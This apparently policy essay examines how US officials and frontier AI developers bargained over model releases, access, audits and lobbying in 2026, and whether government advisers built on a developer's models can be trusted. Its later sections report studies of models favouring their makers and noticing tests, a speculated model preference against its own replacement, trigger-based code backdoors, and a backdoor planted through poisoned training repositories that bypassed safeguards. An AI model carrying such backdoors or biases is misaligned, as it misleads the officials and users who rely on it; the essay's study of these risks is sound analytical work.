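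### The June restrictions

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered that foreign nationals be barred from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to take both models offline. Officials wanted to contain the models' hacking abilities, and Anthropic wanted to keep its customers.

The government may have known less than Anthropic about the danger. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert who also works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider. He found no risks beyond those of publicly available models, including Chinese ones. He said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry thought the government's action had a factual basis. But he had seen only part of the evidence, and officials may have had classified information. If he was right, Anthropic was better informed than the government but still lost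 its newest products for at least two weeks.

Anthropic recovered its models through negotiation. On 26 June the government allowed a limited release of Mythos 5, and Lutnick wrote that the company's work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress". Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer model, stayed offline that day. By November the company was selling a successor, so the government's order had only delayed its business.

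OpenAI faced a milder version of the same problem. It wanted to release GPT-5.6 Sol broadly and said the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold, but the administration asked it to hold back. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke with Lutnick on 24 June, and two days later the company opened the model to about 20 customers that the administration had approved. OpenAI publicly objected to making such a process the long-term default and said it expected broader availability within weeks.

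Testing models before release was voluntary under the June executive order, and the order's framework was unfinished, so OpenAI could apparently have refused. But it had just seen officials force a competitor's models off the market. O'Brien's account mentions no threat to do the same to OpenAI, though officials may not have needed to make one. Forcing one company's models off the market can weaken the bargaining position of every other company that might face a similar order. In the earlier Nash example, if a developer believes that failed talks would leave it with 10 points instead of 20, the settlement it can expect falls from 45 to 40.

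Delay also hurt the companies more than the officials. Both companies were exploring public share sales, and the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the restrictions "hugely bearish" for investors, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. In Rubinstein's model, the side that loses less from delay gets the better terms. The administration also had reason to hurry, because Sacks and others close to Trump warned that the limits would hold American companies back against Chinese ones. Two security evaluations had found that Chinese systems already matched the best US models on cybersecurity. That pressure might have shortened the restrictions, but public accounts don't show how much it influenced Lutnick.

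### Control over partner lists in July

On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the administration was now dictating which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, officials did this through a programme called Gold Eagle. Anthropic now needed their approval for its list of Project Glasswing partners, as did OpenAI for its equivalent, Daybreak, according to the same article. Three months earlier, Anthropic had chosen the Glasswing partners itself.

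The White House called participation "voluntary", but CNBC's sources disagreed. Both could be describing the same arrangement, since a company may be legally free to ignore an official's objection and still expect an order like the one of 12 June if it does. The programme's written terms would help settle the matter, as would a case in which a developer suffered no consequences after admitting a partner that officials had rejected.

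If CNBC's sources are right, the administration gained what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, or effective control, over access, although no statute gave it the formal right to approve customers. The developers had built the models and knew them best, but that knowledge did not give them control over who used them. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had complained in June that appointees were deciding access company by company, with no law, process or oversight.

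### The White House accord

The administration took a different approach to safety rules. On 29 September, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, one page of voluntary commitments. The vice president said that day that the administration preferred to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

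According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), each company promised four layers of control. Each company would monitor its models during training and use, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire independent outside auditors to assess it, and have an independent board committee review the audit reports and enforce repairs. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

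These terms would please the developer in the audit talks, which wanted to choose its own auditor, because the accord lets each company do so. None of the four layers includes a government inspector. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They promised only to "aim" for a first meeting of the board committees by that date.

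The administration had repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation before the meeting, so the companies did not have to talk it out of anything. Because the two sides wanted roughly the same agreement, its terms are weak evidence that the companies' negotiators, or their AI advisers, bargained better than the government. The accord might have been just as light if the companies had prepared for it with last year's models.

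The government also kept legal powers that could still lead to binding obligations for the companies. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, has demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI about security incidents and privacy policies. A new interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. It has 120 days from its creation on 4 October, or until about the start of February 2027, to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

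### Lobbying and campaign money

US companies must report their federal lobbying expenses every quarter. The table below compares the two developers most involved in these disputes. If lobbying spending decided the disputes, the developer that spent more should have received better treatment.

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Main events |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $1.56 million | $1.02 million | Pentagon excludes Anthropic |
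| April to June | $1.97 million | $1.20 million | Commerce order against Anthropic; OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 Sol |
| July to September | $2.11 million | $1.53 million | Appeals court upholds the exclusion; companies sign the accord |

Anthropic's first-quarter figure comes from LegiList, a website that copies the public filings. Both companies' second-quarter figures come from Quartz (2026), and their third-quarter figures come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), which took them from the filings. OpenAI's first-quarter figure is its half-year total of $2.22 million, from PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), minus its second-quarter figure. Nvidia reported $2.15 million for the third quarter, but it used a different accounting method, so its figure is not strictly comparable.

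Anthropic spent more on lobbying than OpenAI in every quarter but received much harsher treatment. A company in trouble has more reason to lobby, so this doesn't show that the lobbying failed, and Anthropic might have fared even worse without it. Anthropic spent only $840,000 in the last quarter of 2025, and nearly doubled that as its fight with the Pentagon began. In the first quarter, it lobbied on topics including defence procurement, supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy", according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). After the June order, federal rules on the release of new models became one of the industry's main concerns, PYMNTS reports.

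OpenAI's third-quarter filing shows that the company contacted Congress, the White House and several agencies about cybersecurity tests for frontier models, ways of overseeing AI safety, and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. The day before the quarter ended, six competitors agreed at the White House to meet regularly and set safety standards. The filing shows that OpenAI raised these subjects, but not that it shaped the text of the agreement.

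The amounts are also small for companies of this size. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. If an AI adviser let a company spend the same amount but give legislators more of the help that Hall and Deardorff describe, the quarterly reports would not show the increase.

Campaign spending was much larger, but most of it targeted Congress, not the executive officials who made these decisions. Super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums independently of candidates, fought on both sides of AI regulation. Leading the Future, which favours light federal rules, said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 (HR NEWS, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million. Anthropic helped fund a rival, Public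 First, which wants stricter rules. In April, Anthropic also set up a conventional political action committee, to which employees can each give up to $5,000 a year (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates*, 2026).

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) used federal election records to track spending by two networks, Public First and Leading the Future. They spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on one New York contest, according to the summary of that analysis in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost that primary in June even though the network supporting him outspent the one opposing him. By the November elections, Public First had spent more than $63 million by its own count and Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV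 Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, as did at least 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future supported. Leading the Future's success rate was higher partly because it backed many candidates in safe seats.

The winners were not in Congress during these disputes, so their votes cannot explain the results. Fear of well-funded opponents might have influenced sitting legislators, but Congress did not order either restriction. Personal relations with the president, which don't appear in lobbying totals, could matter more, and Amodei's were notably worse than Altman's. The effect of those relations is hard to separate from other differences between the companies, since Anthropic was also the one that refused the Pentagon's terms, sued the government and warned officials about Mythos.

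### Whether the developers used their unreleased models

Anthropic's staff got an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, the same day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. For the two days before Anthropic refused, it had a model that nobody outside the company could use. Its lawyers and policy staff might have asked the model how the Pentagon would respond, which laws Hegseth could invoke or how a court would read the word "manipulate". They might equally have had no access to it, or no interest in consulting it about a question of principle.

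The cited accounts of these disputes contain no direct evidence that a developer used an unreleased model to plan its dealings with government. They describe meetings, letters, contracts and lawsuits, but not how either side prepared. Lobbying reports cover spending, subjects and the offices contacted, but not the tools lobbyists used.

The best record would be a company's own log of model use by its policy and legal teams, with the date, model version, question and answer. Investigators would also need the team's drafts from before and after each session to tell whether the advice changed anything. Suppose a log showed that on 25 February an Anthropic lawyer asked Mythos Preview about supply chain laws, and a memo the next day contained a new fallback plan based on the answer. That would be direct evidence of use, though not proof that the plan improved the result. Sworn testimony from staff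 or authenticated internal messages could provide similar evidence. Companies would probably resist releasing such records, especially any prepared by a lawyer.

Without these records, it is hard to judge the quality of the developers' advice from the outcomes. Anthropic may have received excellent advice and still lost, because advice could not remove a power the other side already held. The advice may even have been to refuse. Refusing let the company keep a principle it valued, and its business continued to grow.

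Legal power explains the outcomes better than money or advice. Hegseth went from ultimatum to formal designation in seven days, and Lutnick issued his order three days after Fable 5 went on sale. The D.C. Circuit did not rule on the designation until 206 days after Hegseth made it. In April, officials had no apparent way to control the release of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic made the decision alone. But legal power does not explain why the administration restricted models in June and settled for voluntary promises in September. That depended on what officials wanted, which lobbying, advice or politics could have influenced. The sample is also small, covering one administration and a handful of disputes, most of them centred on one company.

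On this evidence, a government can override any advantage a developer gets from better advice if it has the legal power to do so and acts quickly. But the government did not necessarily choose well. The Pentagon gave up a model it had wanted to keep using, one court found its conduct unlawful, and Stamos saw no technical basis for the order against Fable. A regulator that can neither stop a release nor cancel a large contract would have to rely much more on persuasion and its own understanding of the issues, where a weaker adviser would hurt it most.

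## Why access alone may not give public bodies good advice

If the developer in the audit talks gave the regulator its newest model on the day its own staff got it, the access gap would be zero, but the regulator could still negotiate as badly as before. For a model to improve a public decision, officials need permission to use it, staff who can question its answers, a secure way to give it the relevant files, time to check what it produces, and a decision-maker who will act on the result. If any of these is missing, a stronger model may bring no extra benefit.

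For example, suppose the regulator has two days to finish the draft audit rule, which contains 20 loopholes. Last year's model finds 10 of them and the new one finds 16. The regulator's lawyers have to confirm each loophole before they rewrite the clause, and they can get through four a day, so they repair eight whichever model they use. The new model would help only if it listed the most serious loopholes first or raised fewer false alarms. With two more days, the lawyers could repair all 16 loopholes that the new model found, compared with 10 from the old one.

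### Why governments adopt AI slowly

Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) explains why the US federal government was falling behind private companies in using AI. Agencies have too little money for new technology and must spend it through convoluted procurement procedures. They also struggle to recruit technical staff, because private companies pay more and government hiring and security clearances are slow. Much of their data is sensitive or still on paper, and their old computer systems often cannot exchange information. Legal requirements add more work. Officials have little reason to work through these obstacles, since they risk trouble if a new tool fails and gain little if it succeeds.

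In early 2025, private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans did. The Department of Defense accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts, so civilian agencies were further behind than the government as a whole. Forethought expected the gap to widen, because organisations that use AI well gain money and experience that help them use more of it. But it thought the gap might stop growing if the government made AI adoption a top priority.

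The Trump administration has since done roughly that, and buying AI has become much easier. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for federal agencies, introduced USAi, a set of tools that runs on models from several companies, according to IT Brew's *The federal government keeps making AI partnerships. Now what?* (2026). In September 2026 the agency secured a 50% discount on OpenAI's models for federal employees, with no minimum spend, according to McGreevy and Mizell's *Trump admin partners with OpenAI to equip federal employees with artificial intelligence* (2026). Agencies also get new models sooner. By 4 August they could use GPT-5.6 models for government work, according to Kelley's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026). That was 39 days after OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol to its first approved customers.

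Official use seems to have grown too. *AI Integrity*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the share of federal employees who use AI daily at over 60%. Frequent use doesn't necessarily make much difference to their work. A State Department official estimated that StateChat, the department's chatbot, saves people about two hours a week on average (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). That is about 5% of a 40-hour week, and most of it probably comes from drafting and summarising.

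Congress has also approved commercial chatbots, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) describes. House staff may use Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and the House bought 6,000 Copilot licences, about half of which are in use. The Senate has approved all of these chatbots except Claude. According to the Senate's memo, published by 404 Media, every employee can use Copilot Chat at no cost, while Gemini and ChatGPT require a licence.

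Permission is no longer the main obstacle in Congress. Most staffers told reporters they did not know the rules on AI, and nobody could name a case in which either chamber had disciplined someone for breaking them. One House office filed a summary of a defence bill amendment that still contained a time stamp and the words "Claude responded". The mistake was harmless, but it suggests nobody read the summary carefully before filing it.

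Staff also can't always give the tools the relevant files. House guidance bars them from entering sensitive material, such as constituents' information. In the Senate, it was unclear how aides who handle classified information should use the approved chatbots, according to The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*. The House version of Copilot won't criticise parties or politicians, so it can't do some of a political adviser's work.

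The federal government has fewer people to check an AI adviser's answers. It hired about 68,000 people in 2025 and lost about 317,000, according to a November 2025 count that IT Brew cites. In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the Department of Agriculture, said keeping a person involved in every AI task was "untenable" because his agency lacked the staff and contractors. He would let AI agents work alone only with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring, Will reports. These controls could stop an agent from damaging a network, but they would not reveal an error in its analysis of an audit clause.

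All of these figures are American. They are weak evidence of what the EU's AI Office or a British regulator can use, because those bodies buy their tools under different rules.

### The case for adopting faster, and the case against

Forethought recommends simplifying how agencies buy AI by writing standard contract terms and letting one agency rely on another's security approval. It also recommends raising technical salaries, speeding up hiring and clearances, and replacing old computer systems. In case adoption stays slow, it proposes teams of outside experts that the government could bring in during a crisis. A regulator with six weeks to negotiate an audit rule could use such a team to question the model and check its answers.

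By late 2026 the government had made more progress on procurement than on staffing. Discounts and faster approvals make it easier to get a model, but agencies that lose experienced staff have fewer people who can judge its answers. More money for licences would not have helped the lawyers who could check only eight loopholes.

The main objection to faster adoption is that it brings errors and dependence. Forethought acknowledges that rushed agencies might use unreliable systems where mistakes are dangerous, and that those who control a government's AI systems could influence what the systems do or get access to sensitive data. Agencies that rely heavily on AI companies may also find it harder to oversee them. Forethought therefore suggests separating the incentives of officials who buy AI from those of officials who regulate its makers.

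It answers the objection by arguing that delay also has risks. A government that adopts little AI now may have to adopt a lot during a crisis, when it has less experience and perhaps fewer suppliers to choose from. This is a good argument for starting early if early use teaches officials to judge the tools. It is weaker when agencies use AI to replace the people who would have learned to judge them.

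Gaps in record-keeping could make errors harder to trace. Will (2026) reports in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* that National Archives guidance exempts AI use for "personal convenience" from the rules on retaining records. If officials asked a model an early question about audits and treated this as personal convenience, nobody could later check whether the answer had favoured the company that made the model.

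### Whether models favour their makers

A government that asks a developer's model how to regulate that developer is taking advice from a supplier with a stake in the answer. The most direct worry is that the model favours its maker. Finke and Casper (2026) tested this in *Corporate Loyalty* with 21 models from seven companies. They registered their hypotheses in advance, then used 25 prompt templates to have the models discuss 206 negative news stories about the companies. Other AI models graded how favourable each answer was without being told which model had written it.

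Some AI models are more positive about every company, and some stories are worse than others, so Finke and Casper used a statistical model to adjust for the AI model, the story, the template and the grader. Their measure of partiality shows how much more favourably, after these adjustments, a company's models discussed their maker's controversies than those of other companies. A score of 1 would mean that the models were always entirely favourable to their maker and entirely unfavourable to other companies, and a score of 0 would mean no difference in treatment.

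| Company | Partiality toward itself | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The evidence of partiality is strong for the first four companies, though the effects for Anthropic and OpenAI are small. Finke and Casper found no evidence of it for the other three.

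Finke and Casper used one template to ask models whether a story was a reason to regulate the company more. Given a story about OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered that the allegation alone was not a valid reason. Finke and Casper chose this as an especially favourable answer, but an impartial lawyer could easily have written it. An official who asks a model one question can't tell whether the answer is biased, because the bias appears only in averages over many answers.

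At each of the four companies whose models showed partiality, the newest model was the least partial. Partiality may be declining, or the pattern may be due to chance. Newer models may also have been better at recognising when they were being tested. Two Claude models showed some suspicion of this in at least 23 answers.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, looked for the same bias in forecasts and research, which are closer to a strategic adviser's work. In one experiment, a user considering an investment in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic than when it was a competitor. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

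In another experiment, a user choosing between an interesting job and a better-paid but duller one asked only for relevant research papers. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can make dull jobs more meaningful in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of the paper also supported leaving the current job more strongly when Anthropic was making the offer. Similarly, a model could give a regulator a list of studies on audits that is accurate but omits the ones most inconvenient for its maker.

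About 55% of Fable 5's answers mentioned a possible conflict of interest when the user's job offer came from Anthropic, but only about 6% did when Anthropic was the user's current employer. For most of the other models, fewer than 1% of answers mentioned one. A regulator therefore cannot rely on a model's answers to include a warning about a possible conflict of interest.

Hiding the developer's name may reduce a model's bias towards the company that made it. Betley and colleagues asked AI agents to pick the best of four answers to each question. The same model had written all four, but each was labelled as the work of a different model. On mathematical proofs, an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 picked the answer labelled Claude Opus 3 37% of the time and the one labelled GPT-4o 26% of the time. An unbiased agent would have picked each label 25% of the time. In a similar test with general questions,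 the bias disappeared when the researchers told the agent to load only the questions and answers. A regulator could likewise replace the developer's name with "Company A", although a model might recognise the company from the facts of the case.

Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models, so their results are not a fair ranking of companies. They also note that many of the biases are small. Neither study tested negotiation advice or the unreleased models that developers' own staff use. A regulator could run a more relevant test by giving a model 100 draft audit clauses twice, once with its maker's name and once with a competitor's. If the model recommended fewer unannounced inspections for its maker, the difference would show how many inspections the regulator might lose by following its advice.

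*Justice After Identity* (2026) points out that a model's advice on oversight could also reflect goals connected to its own continued use. For instance, the model might recommend against a rule that would require agencies to replace it. This concern is theoretical and separate from the measured bias toward a company.

### Loyalties hidden in a model

The experiments on bias looked for a tendency that shows up across ordinary questions. A hidden loyalty could be much harder to find, because someone has deliberately trained the model to serve a particular party and to hide that it does so. IAPS distinguishes these secret loyalties, which would operate in many situations, from backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a specific trigger is present.

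Some AI models already have backdoors. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, in an essay for the US think tank FAI, describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove the trigger failed. Outsiders can plant backdoors too. According to IAPS, a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator planted one in 2025 by putting malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The backdoor let users bypass the model's safeguards.

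A sophisticated secret loyalty is still a theoretical concern. IAPS judged that current models lacked the awareness and ability to scheme on someone's behalf across many situations, but thought they might gain them soon. A developer would also take a large risk by building such a loyalty into a model it sells to its own regulator, because an engineer could expose it. Ordinary bias is less risky for the company because it can arise by accident. Finke and Casper suggest, for example, that a model might become biased towards its developer if its training data includes employees' positive writing about the company.

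### Confidential questions and lost service

Users get better advice when they tell an AI adviser more about their position, but the company that runs it may then learn more too. Suppose an official at a regulator asks the developer's model whether to give up unannounced visits in return for full access to records. Anyone at the company who could read the question would know which concession the regulator was considering. In the earlier bargaining example, a side that knew its opponent's limit perfectly took all 20 points that the opponent would otherwise have kept.

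Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, has raised concerns about how the government passes sensitive data to its AI suppliers, according to IT Brew. The risk that a developer would use an official's questions in a negotiation is still theoretical. A contract can forbid this, but the regulator would have to trust the company to comply or find a way to inspect its systems.

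In 2026, State Department staff were still allowed to use AI but had to switch to a weaker adviser. On 27 February, after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The State Department moved StateChat from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's older GPT-4.1, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026). GPT-4.1's training data ended in May 2024, 13 months earlier than Claude's, according to Defense One's *StateChat users move to older AI model as State dumps Anthropic* (2026).

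The effects varied between agencies. About 100 engineers at the Treasury switched easily to other coding tools, but it was unclear whether two NASA chatbots had backup models, according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. The Office of Personnel Management had listed Claude as a tool for "summarization, drafting, and decision support", according to FedScoop's *OPM drops Claude, adds Grok and Codex to AI use disclosure*. It expected no disruption because it was still testing the model. Replacing a model is harder once it is part of many systems, because staff have to remove each connection separately, according to Scientific American.

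The president ended service in these cases. A developer could also withdraw its model to pressure a regulator, though none of these agencies lost access to Claude that way. Either withdrawal could leave negotiators without their adviser halfway through talks.

### Testing the remedies

Each of the main remedies addresses only some of these problems. In the table below, government-controlled hosting means running a supplier's model on computers the government controls. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run.

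| Remedy | Bias toward the maker | Hidden loyalties | Exposed questions | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models from several suppliers | Helps | Helps if the models don't share the loyalty | Makes it worse | Helps |
| Government-controlled hosting | No effect | No effect | Helps | Helps if the agency can keep its copy |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Can measure it | Helps, with enough access | No effect | No effect |
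| Open-weight models on the agency's computers | Helps if the maker has no stake | Makes inspection easier | Helps | Helps |
| Human experts | Helps if they are independent | Helps | Helps if they keep secrets | Helps |

Comparing answers from several companies' models works best against a bias that differs between companies. If Claude recommends lighter audits for Anthropic and GPT and Gemini do not, a regulator has a reason to look more closely. The simplest precaution is to leave out the model made by the developer under review. But every developer may prefer light regulation of AI companies, and models from all of them could lean the same way. *Corporate Loyalty* would not have detected a shared bias of this kind, because it measured whether models treated their own maker better than other companies.

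Models from different developers can also share mistakes if they learned from similar data in similar ways. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to predict the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, which Spiro compares with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

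High correlation makes a second or third opinion less useful. If three models have errors of equal variance (a measure of how widely the errors spread), and each pair has a correlation of r, averaging their forecasts leaves this share of the variance:

(1 + 2r) / 3

If a regulator averages estimates from three models whose errors have a correlation of 0.2, the error variance falls to 47% of a single model's. It falls only to 85% if the correlation is 0.77, so the regulator gains little from the two extra models.

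However, 0.77 probably overstates how similarly the models reason. If two forecasters independently give an event a 40% chance and it happens, both are 60 points too low. Their errors match partly because they faced the same outcome. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more broadly that claims about excessive agreement depend on how one expects independent models to behave and on which models and questions one includes. But according to research cited in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, even after allowing for the particular pair. Agreement between three models is therefore some evidence that an audit clause is sound, but much weaker evidence than agreement between three independent lawyers.

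Government-controlled hosting mainly protects confidentiality. If the supplier cannot connect to the computers, it cannot read the agency's questions or change the model without the agency noticing. The agency could also keep using the model if the supplier stopped selling to it, provided the contract allowed this and no government order forbade it. But hosting does not remove the model's biases. The model also becomes outdated unless the supplier sends new versions, so the agency still depends on the supplier for updates.

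Audits for hidden loyalties need deep access to the model. In an experiment that Dillingham and colleagues describe, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. Only teams with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only ask the model questions failed. Most outside auditors can only ask questions. A regulator that wants such an audit would have to negotiate for much more access than an ordinary subscription provides.

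The choice of auditor matters too. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) reports that a December 2025 memo from the White House budget office, meant to keep biased AI out of government, lets suppliers evaluate themselves. Federal testers have a better motive to check whether a model is loyal to a company. But Dillingham and colleagues point out that these testers have little reason to check for loyalty to the executive branch, which employs them and might want that loyalty for its own purposes. Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up an independent technical team for this work, and outside researchers to start testing commercial models in the meantime.

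Open-weight models protect well against withdrawal, because the agency already has a copy and no company can switch it off. Auditors can examine the weights without asking permission. But the training data may still be secret, and the DeepSeek backdoor shows that an open-weight model can contain hidden changes. DeepSeek's models also had the second-highest partiality score, though a bias toward DeepSeek would matter less in talks with an American developer. If the best open-weight model is much weaker than the developer's internal one, the regulator accepts a wider access gap in return for independence.

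Human experts can help with every problem in the table, and they may notice when all the models make the same mistake. The Metaculus community predicted much better than the models in Spiro's experiment. Its Brier score (the average squared error of its forecasts, so lower is better) was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model. Those models are now old, and in early 2026 Forethought considered current forecasting systems comparable to strong human performers. Experts may no longer have such a lead, but they can still be useful because they make different mistakes from the models.

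The regulator's experts add less value if they simply adopt the model's answer. Spiro found no significant sign that Metaculus forecasts moved toward the models' predictions after ChatGPT appeared, beyond what new information explained. But the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed, and it covered unusually skilled forecasters. As a precaution, the experts could write down their own view of the draft before they read the model's.

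Experts are expensive, and the developer may be trying to hire the same people. In the audit talks, the regulator could have its experts review the clauses where an error would do the most damage, such as the definition of a large developer, and use the model alone to check cross-references and spelling.

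## Early access for governments

Independent experts and secure hosting would help the regulator get more out of last year's model, but the developer's team would still have a newer one. The most direct remedy is for developers to give public bodies their strongest models early. US and British officials already get some models before release, and a presidential order now sets out how part of the US system should work. But these arrangements are for testing, so they would help the people negotiating an audit rule much less than the phrase "early access" suggests.

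### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave federal agencies 60 days to design a way for developers to share models before release.

The process starts with a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can hack. The agencies choose a threshold, and a model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other security officials and the president's science adviser. Developers can ask for this decision while they are still working on the model.

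The developer of a covered model may then give the federal government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". This access comes with requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and permitted use. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who use the model early mainly to protect critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. The order sets no date for any later public release.

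Developers can decline to take part. Section 3 also states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. The law firm WilmerHale concludes in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that the government gets no veto and that developers keep control of their release dates. Just Security adds that the administration would have needed a statute to create a licensing system lawfully, and the order does not invoke one.

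Critics from different political camps say the voluntary system is a preapproval regime in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes it this way, as does the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which cites the June restrictions and the administration's approval on 8 July of a broad launch of GPT-5.6. The June restrictions did not depend on the order, but they gave other developers a strong reason to volunteer.

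A draft order that Trump declined to sign in May would have given the government up to 90 days of access, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. An even earlier draft would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The final order cut the maximum by two thirds, to 30 days, which was most of the reduction those officials wanted. Developers had an obvious reason to want a shorter review, since they earn nothing from customers on a model under review.

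### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, according to Semafor, and briefed companies on it three days later. The White House decided to share the details only with participating companies (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). It had still not published the framework on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed basic facts that were still unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

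Most public knowledge of the framework's contents therefore comes from leaks. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It excludes open-weight models. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them. Officials from several offices conduct the review jointly. They encouraged companies to submit models that are as close to release as possible.

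That last request makes sense for testing, because an early version may behave differently from the one customers get. But it also means officials first see a model near the end of its internal use, when the developer's staff may have had months of practice with it.

Another reported rule could narrow the access gap by restricting the developer. During the 30-day review, according to Axios, "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean the company's own staff. If she is right, the developer's policy team might temporarily lose access to its newest AI adviser. This would not directly help the regulator's team, and the developer could still use any analysis saved from earlier months. The wording is also vague enough to allow exceptions.

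Outsiders do not know how often developers use the framework. In late August, the NSA's deputy director discussed the agency's role in the testing programme without naming the companies taking part, according to DiMolfetta.

### Testing agreements in the United States and Britain

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was testing models before the order. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, while OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

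*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) describes agreements that let government evaluators assess models before release and test them again afterwards. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the models can do. Testing can take place in classified environments, and specialists from other agencies can join through the TRAINS Taskforce.

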